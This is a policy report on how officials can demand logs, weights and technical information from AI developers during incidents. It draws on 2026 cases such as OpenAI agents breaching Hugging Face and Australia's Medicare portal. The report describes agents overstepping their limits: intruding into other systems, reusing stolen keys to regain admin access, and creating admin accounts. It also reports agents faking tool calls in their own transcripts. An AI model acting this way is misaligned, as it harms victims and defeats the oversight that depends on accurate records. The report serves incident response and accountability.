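# Compelling logs, weights and technical information from AI developers during an incident

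## How fast AI incidents move and what a demand for information involves

When an artificial intelligence system damages something or breaks into somebody's computers, the company that trained it (the developer) usually has the best evidence of what happened. The developer holds the logs (stored records of what the system received, produced and did) and the weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the right software, allow a model to run). It also holds test results, design documents, deployment settings and its employees' knowledge, which lawyers call technical information. Outsiders see only the traces left on their side. A government that wants to know whether the danger is over, or whether the same model is still running somewhere, has to get this material from the developer. It can ask, or it can use an information power, which is a legal power to make a person hand over information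 or allow access to it.

Tax authorities, bank supervisors and competition agencies have used such powers for decades, mostly on matters where a few weeks make little difference. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm or unauthorized access to other people's systems. It can be over in a weekend. In the best documented example, from July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets.

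### The Hugging Face intrusion, date by date

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account, the technical report it published on August 26. Hugging Face's statements agree with that report where the two overlap.

- June 27: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can break into software, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
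- July 5: After a second alert, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet grasp that agents were coordinating with one another. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
- July 11–13: The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face noticed and responded. OpenAI did not know.
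- July 16: Hugging Face made the intrusion public in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had told law enforcement. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered the agents, or even whether that model was a commercial service or one with freely downloadable weights.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had touched OpenAI's data.
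- July 19: A third alert led OpenAI's responders to start shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours later. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- July 20: Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
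- July 21: OpenAI (2026) told the public, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.
- July 23: OpenAI had by now shut down the work involving the internal research models and locked their weights. It found one more version from the same family, and shut that down, on July 29.
- August 26: OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research groups published theirs.

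It is harder to tell what the US government knew and when. Hugging Face had filed a complaint with law enforcement by July 16. It did not know who was responsible when it filed, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and an unnamed person said this contact began as soon as OpenAI learned of the breach. Neither gave a date. On July 23, the FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

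If an official had demanded on July 17 that OpenAI hand over its agents' logs of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have honestly denied having any, because it still thought of itself as a possible victim. But the evidence existed. Hugging Face's investigation turned up an OpenAI server name, and OpenAI's systems held Hugging Face's credentials. An official might have found the connection before July 20 by asking several developers a narrower question, such as whether their systems had contacted particular addresses between particular dates. An official might also have found it by looking more closely at Hugging Face's records, which were available by consent.

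OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. A week after its July 21 statement, OpenAI added that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Business Standard's unnamed source counted three OpenAI models in the attack, but there were two according to the August report. Some of this is normal in the first week of any investigation, but an official who gets a quick answer should expect to ask again.

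*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside review that involved a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the three reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. That window excludes the alerts of June 27 and July 5, which OpenAI disclosed in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with missed warnings of this kind. An authority with an information power can choose which dates to examine, whereas these reviewers worked by invitation and on dates that OpenAI chose.

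### How long other incidents stayed unknown

In the Hugging Face case, the developer learned of its part about a week after the attack ended. In other cases from 2026, this took much longer. The Australian case is the easiest to follow because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on November 23, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by date and hour.

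On June 18 US time, early on June 19 in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. At 2.42 am on September 10, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on September 19.

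Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 and called the response "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

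Anthropic made a similar disclosure on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Muncaster reported a fourth case on September 10 (*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

Incidents have continued since October. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on the Russian site AndreyEx relaying a report by the security outlet BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, on October 20. Trajectory Labs, a small research firm, was running the agents and said it was using a Google model. The story became public on November 16.

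| Case | Event | Developer or operator knew | Government knew | Event to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Of the intrusion by July 16; of OpenAI's role on July 20 at the earliest | At least 7 days for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 (email), September 11 (read) | 83 days to the email |
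| Anthropic models, three organizations | From April | By July 30 | By July 30, from the public disclosure | Up to about 4 months |
| OpenAI agent, New South Wales government | Shortly before October 6 | During testing, through a live alarm | Within 48 hours | 2 days or less |
| Trajectory Labs' agents, Epoch AI | October 20 | By November 16 | By November 16, from press reports | Up to 27 days |

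The New South Wales row comes from Kwon's evidence to the same hearing. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm had allowed it to warn the state government of a new hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is a single case reported by the company, but it is consistent with the Medicare dates. In the Medicare case, about 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed 26 of the last 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54.

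Manifold Security, which sells security software for AI agents, examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12 percent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the true delay is probably longer than 70 days.

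There is some evidence of how much the public isn't told about AI incidents. OpenAI said on September 25 that it had notified dozens of third parties, including government bodies, about its models' behavior, a disclosure CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that these included the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By the October hearing, the number of notified organizations had passed 100. On November 16, California sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court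 has tested the claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figures are correct, investigators who asked OpenAI learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

### Whether a demand can arrive in time, and at the right address

Some incidents end before anyone can demand information about them. David Kennedy, a former National Security Agency hacker, told CNN that AI agents had broken into a client's systems, stolen data and encrypted everything within 14 minutes, and that the client noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* points out that nobody has verified his account. Even if he exaggerates, an attack that takes minutes is plausible, and no legal demand works that fast. A demand can still establish how the attack happened and whether the same system could do it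 again.

Other incidents leave more time. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* retells an October 29 WIRED report that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture allegedly connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system and left it there for about two months. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. When an incident lasts days or weeks, information that arrives within hours can change which credentials responders cancel and which other victims they warn. There may still be little time to act. California alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected an agent outside its test environment within minutes and that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A regulator who learned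 of the alarm at the same moment would have struggled to serve a notice in that time.

The hardest situation for an official is the one from July 17, in which the developer does not know it is involved. If the official's demand presupposes an incident, the developer can truthfully reply that it knows of none, which doesn't help the official. Demanding that the developer search for evidence can work, but it takes time. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for past misbehavior, using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If a regulator gives a company three days to say whether its agents ever touched a certain network, the company may not be able to find out in time.

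The developer may also be the wrong party to ask, or only one of several, because whoever ran the agent often holds records that the developer does not. If the Pentagon allegations are correct, the contractor's machine and the Pentagon's own servers would hold the best record of what the agent did there, while Anthropic could have at most the text that passed through its service. In the Epoch AI case, the victim could not confirm which model had attacked it and had to rely on what Trajectory Labs said. An official who went directly to Google would have needed the operator's account details before Google could find anything.

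### The instruments

Officials have eight basic ways to get information, which differ mainly in who has to agree beforehand and what happens if the recipient refuses. The details vary by statute, so the table gives the usual pattern.

| Instrument | What it is | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | An official asks, by letter, email or telephone | Nothing follows in law |
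| Reporting duty | A statute or contract obliges a company to report certain events within a set time, without waiting for a question | A fine or loss of the contract, if the authority ever finds out |
| Information notice | A regulator demands specified information in writing, with a deadline and a penalty (the usual UK term) | The regulator can usually impose the penalty itself |
| Administrative subpoena | A US agency demands documents or testimony without a judge's prior approval | The agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it |
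| Examination | A supervisor uses a standing right to go through a regulated firm's records and systems, without alleging a violation | The supervisor can act against the firm, in some industries against its license |
| Inspection | Officials visit the premises and look at or copy what is there | A fine, or a return visit with a judge's authority |
| Warrant | A judge authorizes officers to search for and take evidence, usually of a crime | Officers need no consent, though encrypted data may be useless to them |
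| Court order | A judge orders a person to hand something over | Contempt of court |

Several kinds of request for information followed the Hugging Face incident. In August a group of 15 states wrote to OpenAI and told it to keep its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office described the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter does not by itself compel the company to do anything. On August 24 Alabama, one of the 15, followed it with a subpoena. In September Reuters and Axios reported inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and by Senator Josh Hawley. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was invited to the Australian hearing but was free to decline, and he sent Kwon instead.

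The Pentagon case illustrates a reporting duty and how such a duty can fail. A standard clause in US defense contracts requires contractors to report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have done so. Accenture says it met all its obligations, and nobody has publicly established whether the clause applied. When a reporting duty works, the authority receives the information without spending time asking for it, but the company decides, at least at first, whether an incident qualifies.

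When a model does something that no person told it to do, a civil power that requires no suspicion of crime will often be quicker to use than a warrant, even though it is formally weaker. A warrant needs no cooperation, but a judge will normally want grounds to suspect a crime, and many computer crimes depend on intent. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on July 21 that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. In October, Australia was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken its laws.

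### The sum of delays

Statutes advertise one number, the deadline for an answer. The wait that matters to the official has five parts:

time to usable information = finding a legal basis + drafting and approval + response time + enforcement time + time to analyse

Response time runs from the date the demand is served to the date the answer is due. Enforcement time is any further time needed to make an unwilling recipient comply, usually through a court, and is zero if the recipient cooperates.

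In an invented case, the law gives a developer three days to respond to a demand for information. The agency's lawyers first need five days to settle which statute covers an accident inside a test environment, and drafting the demand and getting it signed takes another four. The developer objects on the third day after receiving it, and a court takes 30 days to reject the objection. Engineers then spend a week making sense of the files, which brings the total to 49 days. Cutting the statutory deadline to one day would reduce the total to 47 days, while avoiding the objection would reduce it to 19. In this case, the company's willingness to cooperate affects the wait far more than the statutory deadline does.

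The five parts can overlap. A developer may hand over records in batches, which lets analysis start early. An agency that drafted its demand before any incident can also cut the time for the first two parts close to zero. The sum is best treated as the time an authority with no preparation would wait for a complete answer.

Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI is an example of the first two parts. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and the attorney general served the subpoena on August 24, so 34 days passed before the response time began. Finding a legal basis also took some effort. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that the investigation concerns possible violations of the state's consumer protection laws, and that the attorney general asked for safety protocols, records of model behavior and an account of the damage. The Alabama Attorney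 General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the inquiry the same day. Two days later, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology. The subpoena may still produce information that the company left out, but the public report was a faster way for the attorney general's office to learn what had happened.

The Medicare case shows that getting information can take a long time even when legal steps add no delay. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email of September 10, so Services Australia needed no statute and faced no refusal. The agency still took a day and a half to see the message and five days to confirm the problem. It brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, only after that. The directorate contacted OpenAI on September 16 and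 the next day helped to schedule a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for September 22, 12 days after the offer. Services Australia spoke with OpenAI before then, on September 19. Most of this time went on triage and on working out who in government should know.

The last part, analysis, takes work that is easy to underestimate. Hugging Face ran AI models over more than 17,000 recorded actions and rebuilt the timeline in hours, a job it would normally have expected to take days. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI analyzing one week of events, in which the agents had coordinated through a shared message board. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. An agency would probably run into the same problem. Hugging Face switched to a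 model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own machines, and advised other defenders to have one vetted and ready before they need it.

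## Choosing what to demand: logs, weights or technical information

During an incident, an official usually wants to know whether the system is still running, what it has accessed or changed, who is behind it, whether it could do something worse, and how other possible victims can detect it. These questions require different records, and the developer often holds only some of them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools.

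A tool call is a command that an agent sends to other software. A container is a temporary, isolated computer environment in which an agent often works. A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator gives a model. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software when it connects to the developer's service (the API).

| Question | Records that answer it | Usual holder | When they may not exist |
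|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still running? | List of running jobs and deployments, related model versions, active API keys | Developer, or the cloud host that serves the model | Somebody runs a private copy of the weights |
| What did it touch? | Agent transcripts, tool-call and network records, container snapshots | Developer for its own runs; otherwise customer, cloud host or tool provider | The container expired, or the agent altered the record |
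| Who is behind it? | Account, payment and API-key records; prompts and system prompt | Developer, cloud host or customer | The contract rules out storing prompts |
| Could it do worse? | Pre-release test results, safeguard settings, new tests on the exact version | Developer, sometimes outside evaluators | Nobody tested for the ability in question |
| How can others detect it? | Network addresses, account names, stolen credentials, software flaws | Developer and victims, each with a part | Nobody has yet compared the two sides' records |

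### What the records established in July

An official's question has to cover the attacking model, any version trained from it, and the accounts, keys and programs it left behind. Asking OpenAI only whether the model had stopped would not have been enough. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and forgery code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

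Agent transcripts (the step-by-step record of an agent's inputs, visible reasoning, actions and results) are the most detailed evidence of what a system accessed or changed, but they can be inaccurate or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed contained faked tool calls, in which the agent had replaced the displayed command with another. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. None had timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. An official should also ask for network records, preferably from a system that the agents could not write to.

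Some of the best evidence was outside OpenAI. The agents kept files, including the Hugging Face credentials, in an account at an outside storage service from July 9 to July 13, and they used a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, as a base.

Account records identify the account holder, who may not be the person who used the account. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. If no person intended the harm, the task, the system prompt and the safeguard settings will explain more than the account records. The settings also help investigators judge whether the system could do worse. Both models in the July attack ran without the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous activity) that protect OpenAI's public products, so tests of the public version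 would reveal little about what the models could do that week.

Information that helps others detect an attack is the smallest item on the list and often the most urgent. For example, the credentials, server name and account name that connected the two companies' investigations on July 20 would fit on one page.

Asking for people by name also helps. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it gave them. An official who receives only files has no good way to learn this.

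### How long the records last

OpenAI's *Your data* explains how long the company keeps what customers send through its API. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models* do the same for Claude. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards, currently its Fable and Mythos models.

| Company | Record | Normal period |
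|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Stored conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI | Files in containers that OpenAI hosts | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic | API prompts and outputs, most models | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs, Covered Models | At least 30 days |
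| Anthropic | Data in code-execution containers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Business customers' Claude Code and Cowork sessions, where its Compliance API captures them | Six years by default |
| Anthropic | Content that its safety systems flag | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven |

For most models, 30 days is the maximum retention period, and an official can't count on logs lasting that long. Anthropic's pages are also hard to reconcile. One says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while another says it does not retain conversation content by default outside Covered Models. The safest course is to ask which rule applied to the account in question. Even a full 30 days is well short of Manifold Security's 70-day median for disclosure. In the Epoch AI case, a log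 kept for 30 days would have been three days from deletion when the story became public.

How long developers keep consumer chats depends largely on the user. Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands*, which concerns a lawsuit over ChatGPT logs, gives the same period for deleted conversations in business versions of ChatGPT, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them longer.

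These retention periods all apply to customers' data. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were running inside OpenAI, where customer policies don't apply. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs, so it had kept those records for weeks. For internal runs and pre-release tests, an official has to ask the developer what it keeps and for how long.

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these contracts because they handle confidential material. A demand for the text of a conversation may then produce nothing, even if the developer cooperates.

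Some useful material survives under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI collects account and usage data that contain no customer content. Both companies also offer features that store data regardless of the contract, including file uploads and hosted agent sessions. The official should therefore ask which features the customer used, and treat "we have zero retention" as an incomplete answer.

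A newer arrangement lets customers store the logs themselves. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes a system that Anthropic began rolling out in late November 2026. Business customers who use Fable and Mythos must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data. If it finds a problem, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but only the customer can read the text that triggered it. In the meantime, some customers can use the Fable models with no retention.

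OpenAI previewed something similar in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company would receive a signal giving the type of activity but no customer content. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. If customers widely adopt these products, a demand to the developer will increasingly produce only an alert and a customer's name, and the official will need a second demand to get the conversation.

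An official who knows only that Claude was involved in an incident also needs to find out how the customer used it, because that determines who holds the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retained data stays with Amazon if the customer uses Bedrock, while Anthropic handles it if the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. With Google Cloud's agent platform, it stays with Google. Some of Claude's tools, including those that run commands or operate a screen, work on the customer's own machines, and the screenshots and files stay there.

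Anthropic's log of employee access to retained customer conversations deserves a separate request. It records every time an employee reads such conversations from a Covered Model, and reviewers cannot alter it. The log could help establish when someone at the company first looked at the evidence.

### What weights can and cannot do

A government that has the weights can have its own experts run the model, remove its safeguards and test it without relying on the developer's results. They can also compare the weights with a suspected stolen copy. But running a model does not normally change its weights, so the weights contain no record of which systems an agent entered or who gave it the task. Some statutes may not cover weights.

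Weights alone may not be enough even to test what the model could do. OpenAI had trained the main model involved in the July attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 1,200 agents found a shared message board. Someone who ran a single copy in an empty test environment might see nothing alarming. Testers also need the system prompt, tools and settings.

Moving weights is fairly easy. Take a model of 1.05 trillion parameters, the size given for Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral. A parameter is one of the learned numbers, and developers often store each in 2 bytes:

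size = 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes

time at 10 gigabits a second = (2.1 trillion × 8 bits) ÷ 10 billion bits a second = 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes

time at 1 gigabit a second = 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout. Getting the model running after the transfer takes longer. The agency needs serving code, which is the software that turns the weights into a working model, and enough specialized processors. An Nvidia H200, a common data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 15 of them. The agency also needs engineers who have run models of this size.

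### The risk of a government copy, and the alternatives

Every additional copy of the weights is another that can be stolen, and the theft can't be undone by changing them, as it can with a password. The best-known work on this, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), describes 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the most capable states. It recommends, among other things, keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. An agency that takes a copy during an emergency adds another system to secure, and probably has to set it up in a hurry.

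Attackers also target expert organizations outside the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own offices or systems that year. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Unlike an API key, model weights cannot be cancelled and replaced once stolen.

Officials have several ways to get most of the benefit of the weights without copying them. The quickest is to ask for a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit changes it. At one gigabyte a second, hashing 2.1 terabytes takes about 35 minutes. If the developer gives the official the hash on the first day, the official can later check that the file under test is the same one. A hash won't identify a stolen copy that somebody has retrained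 or compressed, because the file will have changed. To identify one, experts need to compare the weights or the models' behavior.

The official can also ask for a sealed checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights). The developer encrypts the exact version, keeps it on its own premises and promises that nobody will open it without the authority's agreement. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily in July. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. As a result, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model at all, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The official should ask the developer to lock the model against ordinary use but keep a way to test it under supervision.

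Authorized evaluators can test a model on the developer's premises or through an API with safeguards reduced for them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, without its cyber classifiers. They wanted it for analysis, but the same arrangement would work for tests. But the developer runs the machines, can probably see the questions and could in principle supply a different model. An official can reduce the risk of a swapped model, but not remove it, by watching engineers check the file's hash and load it.

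A developer's loss of control over its own systems is an argument for giving the government a copy of the weights. On July 19, agents obtained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, so the weights weren't safe in the developer's custody either. Even then, a sealed copy on a disconnected machine may be enough. In the first few days of most incidents, I expect the official to get answers sooner from a hash, a sealed checkpoint and supervised tests than from a transfer of the weights.

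### Reading what arrives

A developer that cooperates fully can still overwhelm an agency with material. In the July case, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person looking at one a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to get through them all.

The transcripts would take much longer to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for the whole set, more than 30 years of full-time work. Software could process the same text once in about 33 minutes at the rate OpenAI first allowed the reviewers, 40 million tokens a minute, and in just over three minutes at the final rate of 400 million. OpenAI gave the reviewers the computing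 credits they used, which were worth about $400,000 over six days. An agency would need its own budget or would have to ask for the same help.

Random sampling is the easiest way to reduce the work, and it is good for estimating proportions. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. An official could check a developer's data in the same way. But sampling is poor at finding rare things. If 1,000 random messages include no stolen password, the official can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all messages contain one, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). Among 70,000 messages, up to about 210 could still contain one. A single decisive message would have about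 a 1 in 70 chance of being in the sample.

An automated search can cover all the records, but it finds only those that match the search terms. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so the set must have left out most of them. A later search for the message board's name found 1,196 transcripts. The official should ask for the exact search terms along with the results, and should expect to widen them.

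AI models can search for behavior that nobody has thought to list as a keyword. Even ordinary testing now produces so much material that they are needed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 test runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. In *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025) used automated analysis on 2,184 of 25,000 runs. In one of those 2,184 runs, an agent had found the answer to its test online.

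But the AI analysts make mistakes. One that Wijk and colleagues used missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would ease that worry, but it would give one developer's confidential records to a competitor. A model that the agency runs on its own machines avoids both problems, if it is good enough for the work.

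Asking for the developer's own analysis is usually fastest, because its engineers know the systems, but it lets the developer choose what to leave out. The outside review of the July attack formally covered the period from June 26, not July 7 as Fortune reported, but virtually all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read dated from July 7 or later. The review agreement also excluded the extent of the security compromise and whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern. The reviewers wrote that awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. A regulator with legal powers has less reason to worry about this because it doesn't depend on an invitation.

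The agency can sensibly start with the developer's analysis, along with its search terms and exclusions, and then check it against a random sample it picks itself. It can save its own automated search for questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

### A demand for the first six hours

A first demand should ask for things an engineer can find in an afternoon, and specify them by date, time and address. Phrases such as "all documents relating to the incident" make lawyers search every mailbox and let the recipient argue about what counts as the incident. The demand should also work if the developer doesn't know it is involved, as OpenAI didn't on July 17.

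The sample demand below is for a case where a victim has supplied a list of network addresses, account names and file names, which the official attaches as Annex A. It could open like this: "Answer for the period from 00:00 UTC on July 8 to 24:00 UTC on July 13. Send each answer as soon as you have it, and all of them within six hours. If you do not know an answer, write 'not known' and name the person who is finding out."

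| Purpose | Narrow wording | Wording that invites delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find a connection | "Search your outbound network logs for the entries in Annex A. Send the matching lines, and name any logs you could not search." | "Describe your involvement in the incident." |
| Establish whether it is running | "List every job or deployment now using the model behind those connections, or a version trained from it. Mark those you have stopped." | "Confirm that the situation is under control." |
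| Identify the model | "Give the exact version, the hash of each weights file, the system prompt, the tools available and the safeguards that were off." | "Provide the model and all technical documentation." |
| Find other victims | "List the outside domains, accounts and credentials that its agents used. Send a partial list now and update it daily." | "Provide all logs and communications concerning unauthorized access." |
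| Find the operator | "If a customer ran it, give the account name, contact details, API-key identifier and cloud host. State who holds the prompts and outputs and when they will expire." | "Provide all customer data." |
| Judge whether it could do worse | "Send the summary of your latest cyber tests on this version, with the date and safeguard settings." | "Assess the model's risks." |
| Warn others | "List the addresses, file hashes and account names that other organizations should search for today." | "Prepare a full technical report." |
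| Reach someone who knows | "Name one engineer who has read these logs and can take a call within two hours." | "Make relevant personnel available for interview." |

If the search finds nothing, the answer to the first item may be only a few lines long, and the official can move on to the next developer. If it finds a match, the official can use the dates, account names and model versions in the answers to draft a second demand for full transcripts, container snapshots and supervised testing.

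## Preserving evidence and getting emergency disclosure

An official should ask a developer to stop deleting data before asking it to hand anything over. Routine deletion continues during an incident unless somebody intervenes. Responding to the incident can also destroy evidence, because suspending an account or stopping an agent may wipe the container the agent worked in. A preservation request sent to the wrong company does little harm, since the company only sets some files aside and deletes them a few months later.

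### The preservation letter

The usual US tool for preserving evidence is a letter under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The text published by GovInfo requires a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve the records and other evidence in its possession when a governmental entity asks, until a court order or other legal process arrives. Any federal, state or local agency counts as a governmental entity, so regulators can send the letter, as can the police. No judge has to approve it. The duty lasts 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90.

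In the Epoch AI case, a letter sent on November 16, the day the story became public, would have preserved the 30-day logs until February 14, and a renewal would have extended that to May 15.

OpenAI (2025), in its policy on government requests for user data, promises to follow these periods and takes all requests through an online portal. It also warns that without a request, the records may not survive. A letter about a customer's agent could read:

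"Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), preserve for 90 days all records and other evidence you hold for the API key in Annex A, from 00:00 UTC on October 18 to 24:00 UTC on October 21. Include prompts, outputs, tool calls, container files, classifier results and account records. If you suspend the account, save its containers first. Tell us today what you have preserved and what you had already deleted."

The letter doesn't itself require the company to hand over evidence. Anthropic makes this point about user data in its report on government requests for July to December 2025. The letter can't bring back deleted logs, and it covers only records the company already has, not those it creates later. Section 2703(f) has no penalty of its own and doesn't require the company to keep the request secret. OpenAI says it may tell a user about a preservation request when circumstances warrant. An official who suspects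 a customer should therefore ask the company not to tell the customer, though only a court can order this.

An agency with a subpoena or court order for stored content can sometimes require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack.

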